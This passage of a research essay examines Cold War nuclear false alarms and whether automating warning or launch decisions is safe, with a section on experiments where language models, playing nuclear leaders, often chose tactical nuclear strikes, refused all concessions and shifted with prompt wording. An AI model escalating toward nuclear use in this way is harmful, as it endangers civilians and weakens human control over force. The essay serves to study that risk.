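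The data on conferences are also doubtful. Odom counted three Threat Assessment Conferences by June 1978, more than the data allow for any whole year, which makes the estimate too low. A second problem probably makes it too high. Barrett and colleagues describe these conferences as normally following detection by two kinds of sensor, but the October 1979 alarm came from one radar, and the sensors had detected nothing in the November 1979 and June 1980 alerts.

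When Barrett and colleagues assume fewer false alarms, their estimate of the risk falls, but by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. This is because each alarm could lead to disaster, but each one that officers dismiss is also evidence that they are good at dismissing them. A country with few past alarms would know less about how its officers respond.

Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to specific values. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the individual estimates. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the median. These results follow fairly directly from the assumptions, but extra time is valuable even if the exact risk is unknown.

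Other estimates cover nuclear war from any cause. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, shows that a risk of 1% a year would mean more than a 50% chance of nuclear war over a lifetime of about 85 years. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, uses Bayes' rule to conclude that the expected probability of nuclear war over the past 66 years was above 50%, or a little over 1% a year if spread evenly. The agreement between these figures is limited evidence for them, because everyone who makes such estimates has to work from the same few crises and alarms. A report for RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

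### Luck or safeguards

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to test this idea against the more hopeful view that backup systems, training and learning from mistakes let organizations run dangerous technologies very safely. He found more support for Perrow's view. Extra safety devices could cause new accidents, and organizations often failed to learn because people had reasons to hide or minimize errors.

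The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit much of this theory. All three began with work meant to make the system more reliable. The simulation of November 1979 was a test of new equipment. In the first alert of June 1980, the false attack appeared in messages that NORAD sent to check its communications lines. The second, on 6 June, came from an attempt to find the fault behind the first.

Perrow's account fits what happened next much less well. His disasters happen when failures spread faster than people can stop them. In the American alarms, the false data spread quickly and bomber crews reacted quickly, but a launch still required a conference and an order from the president. Blair worried that launch on warning would squeeze these steps into a few minutes, making the later stages more like the fast early ones. His argument is strong for a submarine attack in a crisis but weaker for the alarms that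 occurred, since none of the American ones reached the president for a decision.

Lewis, Williams, Pelopidas and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, read declassified documents, testimony and interviews as evidence that the world has been lucky. *The unbearable lightness of luck* adds that overconfidence in people's control over nuclear weapons is dangerous in itself. Tertrais (2017) disagrees. His review of 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, *“On the brink”—really?*, finds that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, prudent and careful. Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

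In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss in 1979 and 1980 are "greatly exaggerated". He stresses that nobody has ever convened a Missile Attack Conference and that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. He also says American forces could absorb a strike and respond later.

The first point is sound for the period the senators studied. For later decades, Huessy relies on what people have told him at seminars, which is much weaker evidence. Blair's account of NORAD's crisis procedure contradicts the second point, at least for the Cold War. Huessy also allows that the United States might consider launching early in one very unlikely case, a massive missile attack on its homeland, but the false displays showed just such an attack.

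Some of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. Officers who rejected an alarm because working sensors contradicted it were using a safeguard, even if the sensors might have been broken on another day. "Luck" fits better when the outcome depended on something nobody had arranged, such as the timing.

Wright suggests one such coincidence. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union test-launched 50 to 60 missiles a year. If a launch had happened during a false alarm, the sensors would have detected a real missile, apparently confirming the alarm. If the launches were spread evenly over the year, the chance of one during the 33-minute alert of 3 June was about 1 in 290, so the officers did not need much luck to avoid it.

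A false alarm during a crisis would have been a more likely coincidence. Barrett and colleagues put the length of the Cuban missile crisis at 13 to 30 days. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, a crisis that long would have had a roughly 9 to 20% chance of including a false warning of a mass attack. The officers on duty would probably still have found that the sensors showed nothing, but they would have had to trust the sensors while expecting a war, under procedures that made the alarm easier to believe.

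## What the episodes show about automating the decision

Petrov's alarm is a standard example in arguments against automating nuclear weapons, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*. Set out step by step, the usual argument runs:

1. The machine was wrong.
2. A person noticed.
3. A system that executed the warning literally would have launched missiles.
4. Future systems will make similar mistakes.
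5. So a person must keep the decision.

In all three episodes, the machines gave false warnings and people recognized the error. In 1979 and 1980, they did so by comparing the faulty computers' warnings with data from other machines, the satellites and radars, which were working.

### What a literal machine would have done

It is much less clear that a machine would have launched missiles. No American instruction called for firing because a display showed an attack. A machine that followed SAC's instructions literally in June 1980 would have sounded the klaxon and had the bombers' engines started, as SAC's controllers did. A launch would have needed another rule that nobody had written, such as firing whenever a display showed more than 1,000 missiles. That rule would have started a war in November 1979, and again on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds.

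Anyone who built a machine to make this decision would probably have made it check the sensors, because dual phenomenology (confirming an attack with two different types of sensor) was already the main safeguard. A program that required direct sensor data to confirm an attack would have rejected the displays of 1979 and 1980, probably within seconds and without sending any crews to their bombers. The Joint Chiefs gave human officers much the same rule in June 1980.

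A Soviet launch in 1983 was also less likely than Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. They write that Petrov decided not to pass on the warning, and that Soviet leaders might have retaliated immediately if he had. But the General Staff had probably already received the alarm, and a program that followed the Soviet rules, as later sources describe them, would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack, and there were no missiles for them to detect.

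Real launches are harder for a simple rule to handle. The missiles of March 1980 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 were solid objects that gave off heat, so satellites and radars could in principle both have detected them. A designer could make the program ignore small numbers of missiles, but then an attacker could begin with a small strike. Making it wait for a predicted impact point would use up minutes. Each of these rules also covers only a problem that someone has thought of, and the designers of the Thule radar seem to have overlooked the moon.

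People can notice that something is wrong without a rule for it. No rule covered the 3 June display, which showed 220 missiles as having already landed, but the officers could still doubt it. This is the best argument from these episodes for keeping a person involved, though it is more modest than the claim that a machine would have launched.

### How much a person adds

Podvig doubts that a person adds much. In a 2023 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he goes through the June 1980 alerts minute by minute and concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. He suggests that their checklists needed an option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this". He also thinks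 the problem goes beyond checklists, because planners' assumption that an attack could come at any minute will affect the officers' judgement as well as their instructions.

Podvig is a little harsh in arguing that the officers should not have held even a Missile Display Conference on either day, because those calls were routine and talking to the other posts is a good way to find out that your own screen is wrong. His criticism is stronger for the Threat Assessment Conference of 3 June and SAC's second klaxon on 6 June, which went ahead despite good reasons to disbelieve the warnings. But officers had detailed instructions for these steps, so their actions are weaker evidence of how a president, who had no such instructions, would have treated a doubtful warning.

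How much protection a human in the loop gives depends on whether he can judge independently of the machine. Suppose a machine wrongly confirms 10 out of every 1,000 false alarms. An officer with other evidence might catch nine of those ten, while one who has learned to trust the machine might catch only one.

### If one model merged the sensors

Future warning systems may make this independence harder to keep. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, divides the work into "sense", "make sense" and "act". According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to the "make sense" stage, where it would organize and analyse incoming information. The strategy also aims to include nuclear command, control and communications. This makes a merged assessment of many sensors a realistic possibility,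 though it is not evidence that an AI model already assesses missile warnings.

Podvig imagines SAC's officers looking at an AI-generated assessment of the situation instead of a number. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD's staff did not know how the model had reached its conclusion.

A model that combined the sensors might also produce a mistaken picture without the obvious contradictions that the faulty chip produced. If every post received the same picture, comparing screens would not reveal the error. If the satellites reported no launch, the model might even conclude that an enemy had blinded them. According to Blair, NORAD's crisis procedure also allowed that inference. These are guesses, but they concern the checks that worked best in 1979 and 1980.

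Merging the data would not have to remove those checks. Officers could still see the direct readings beside the model's assessment, as SAC did for submarine missiles. But they would have to be able to interpret the readings, which might be difficult with hundreds of sensors, and to keep looking at them after years in which the model had been right. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many would stop looking. Petrov's position in 1983 was perhaps the closest to this one, since he had a high-confidence warning from a computer and no independent sensor that could confirm or refute it in time.

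### The case for better automation

Better automation might prevent many false alarms from reaching an officer. Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the optimists' argument that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and give leaders longer to think, because it can process far more sensor data than people can under time pressure.

The history gives this some support. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its sensor data could have stopped the false counts of June 1980 before any crew ran to a bomber. Software that accounted for the sun's position could have marked the signals from Montana as doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests using AI for predictive maintenance, or finding parts that are about to fail, which might have caught the 46-cent chip.

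Speed could matter even more. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, if officers needed an average of one minute to explain an alarm instead of 3.5, their chance of running out of time in a submarine attack would fall from about 40% to 5%.

None of these improvements requires giving a machine authority to launch. Software that can only flag warnings as doubtful cannot start a war by itself, though it could help an attacker by flagging a real warning. The case for automating parts of the warning system is therefore much stronger than the case for automating the response.

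Even in warning, more computing power will not make up for AI's lack of training data. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that very little real-world data on nuclear war exists. Designers would therefore have to rely heavily on simulated attacks. The false attack of November 1979 was itself a simulation, so a model trained on similar ones might have classified it as real unless it also checked the sensors.

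Biased data can do harm too. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and its operators fed it selective information that tended to confirm their existing fears. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says that AI improves strategic warning but also brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty.

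A few writers want to automate the response as well. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles left so little time to respond that the United States might need an automated system of its own. The shortage of time is real, but Odom's answer in 1980 was safer. He wanted forces and leaders that could survive an attack and respond later.

### Perimeter

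The Soviet Union did automate part of its retaliation. Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", was meant to ensure a response if an American strike killed the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, which was taken to mean that the leaders were dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

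According to the National Security Archive, a few people deep underground controlled the final step in Perimeter. They could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Perimeter was therefore semi-automatic, although people often describe it as a fully automatic doomsday machine.

Petrov had to judge whether a warning was true, but by the time Perimeter's crew received authority to launch, the system had already determined that an attack had happened and that nobody was left to ask. The crew could presumably have refused to launch, but they would have had little means of checking this from an isolated bunker. Blair was uneasy that so few people held launch orders in such a heavily automated system.

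Perimeter was still less vulnerable to these kinds of false alarm than launch on warning would have been. Neither sunlight on clouds nor a faulty chip in a missile counter could have set off its seismic sensors. Its greatest danger was that a real nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident, would coincide with a communications failure.

Governments may also see a bargaining advantage in automation. Schwartz and Horowitz ran experiments with British members of parliament and the public, using an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that people took a nuclear threat more seriously when an automated system would carry it out. This gives a state a reason to reduce human control even if it knows this is dangerous.

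### Language models in simulated crises

Recent experiments have put language models, the technology behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older study in which five models ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since repeated the exercise with much better ones.

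Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

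All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its choices with more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference.

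The accidents are the closest thing in these games to a false alarm, because the other player could not tell that the escalation was unintended. But the escalation had really happened, so a player could misread the opponent's intentions but never had to judge whether an attack had taken place.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use than Payne did. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest against an opponent that kept escalating, while the models in the benchmark recommended one action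 from a list of five.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That would be a serious fault in an adviser, but Jensen and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so it is unclear how much more consistent experts would be. They also note that the list of options left out requests for more information. Officers made such requests in 1979 and 1980, and the benchmark cannot show whether a model would have done the same.

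Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. It launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. But Touchent had designed the game so that launching guaranteed victory at no risk, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a strike in a realistic crisis.

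*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which models play against each other, came closer to testing how models respond to a warning. Its rules included a signal to alert a player to a missile in flight. The signal never went off, because it worked only if the player could already see an enemy silo. In all 46 games that ended in a nuclear strike, the loser received no warning of the missile.

These experiments are evidence against letting language models recommend the use of force, at least without much more testing. But none of them gave a model a convincing warning along with sensor data that contradicted it, so they do not show whether a model would have recognized the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false. A specialized program for reading infrared signals might also behave quite differently from a chatbot playing a president.

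### What governments have promised

By Jensen and colleagues' count, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The best-known statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

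The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026) lists the other commitments. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear weapons decisions. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" such decisions. Russia reported that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, and India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

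Governments have had less success agreeing on a common text. In a resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies on how they would ensure this. Such resolutions do not bind states, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against this one or abstained. The United States and Russia voted against it.

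The published vote counts differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports a committee vote of 115 to 8 in November, with 44 abstentions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports 118 to 9, with the same number of abstentions. The briefing book also labels this a committee vote, but it is probably the final vote in the full Assembly. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

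The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not produce a commitment either. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). According to InDepthNews, the drafters had already removed a passage on AI in nuclear command and control that only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. Uppsala University (2026) notes that many members had wanted to address the risks of AI, and expects talks to continue, including outside the treaty.

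As of December 2026, most nuclear states have promised to keep a person in charge of launch decisions, but they have agreed on very little about the use of AI in warning systems. A president could fully control the decision to launch while relying on a model for everything he knows about the attack. The American law is narrower still, because the principle it protects concerns carrying out a decision the president has already made.

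This gap matters because officers stopped the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 at the warning stage, before the president had anything to decide. The American promise about "informing" decisions, which Britain and France also made in 2022, could cover that stage. But it does not specify what the person must be able to check, so an officer who reads out a model's conclusion might count as a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. To preserve what worked in 1979 and 1980, governments would have to promise that several command posts will receive direct sensor data and have people who can interpret it.

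### Doubting facts and refusing to fire

The episodes are weak evidence for the argument that humans should control weapons of every kind because a human can refuse to kill. None of the officers is known to have believed an attack was under way and refused to respond on moral grounds. Petrov's wish not to start a third world war came closest to a moral motive, but he was deciding what to report while unsure whether the attack was real, and nobody had ordered him to fire.

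Some moral arguments for human control do not depend on these cases. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, accept that AI could help with many nuclear tasks but insist that accountable people must decide whether to use the weapons. That argument would apply even to a machine that never gave a false alarm. Someone who rejects it could still want a person to check the warnings because machines make mistakes.

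The alarms mainly show that human checks on automated weapons can work when people have independent evidence and time to confer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had little of either. A human approved that shot, so a rule requiring human approval of every shot would not have saved the two airmen.
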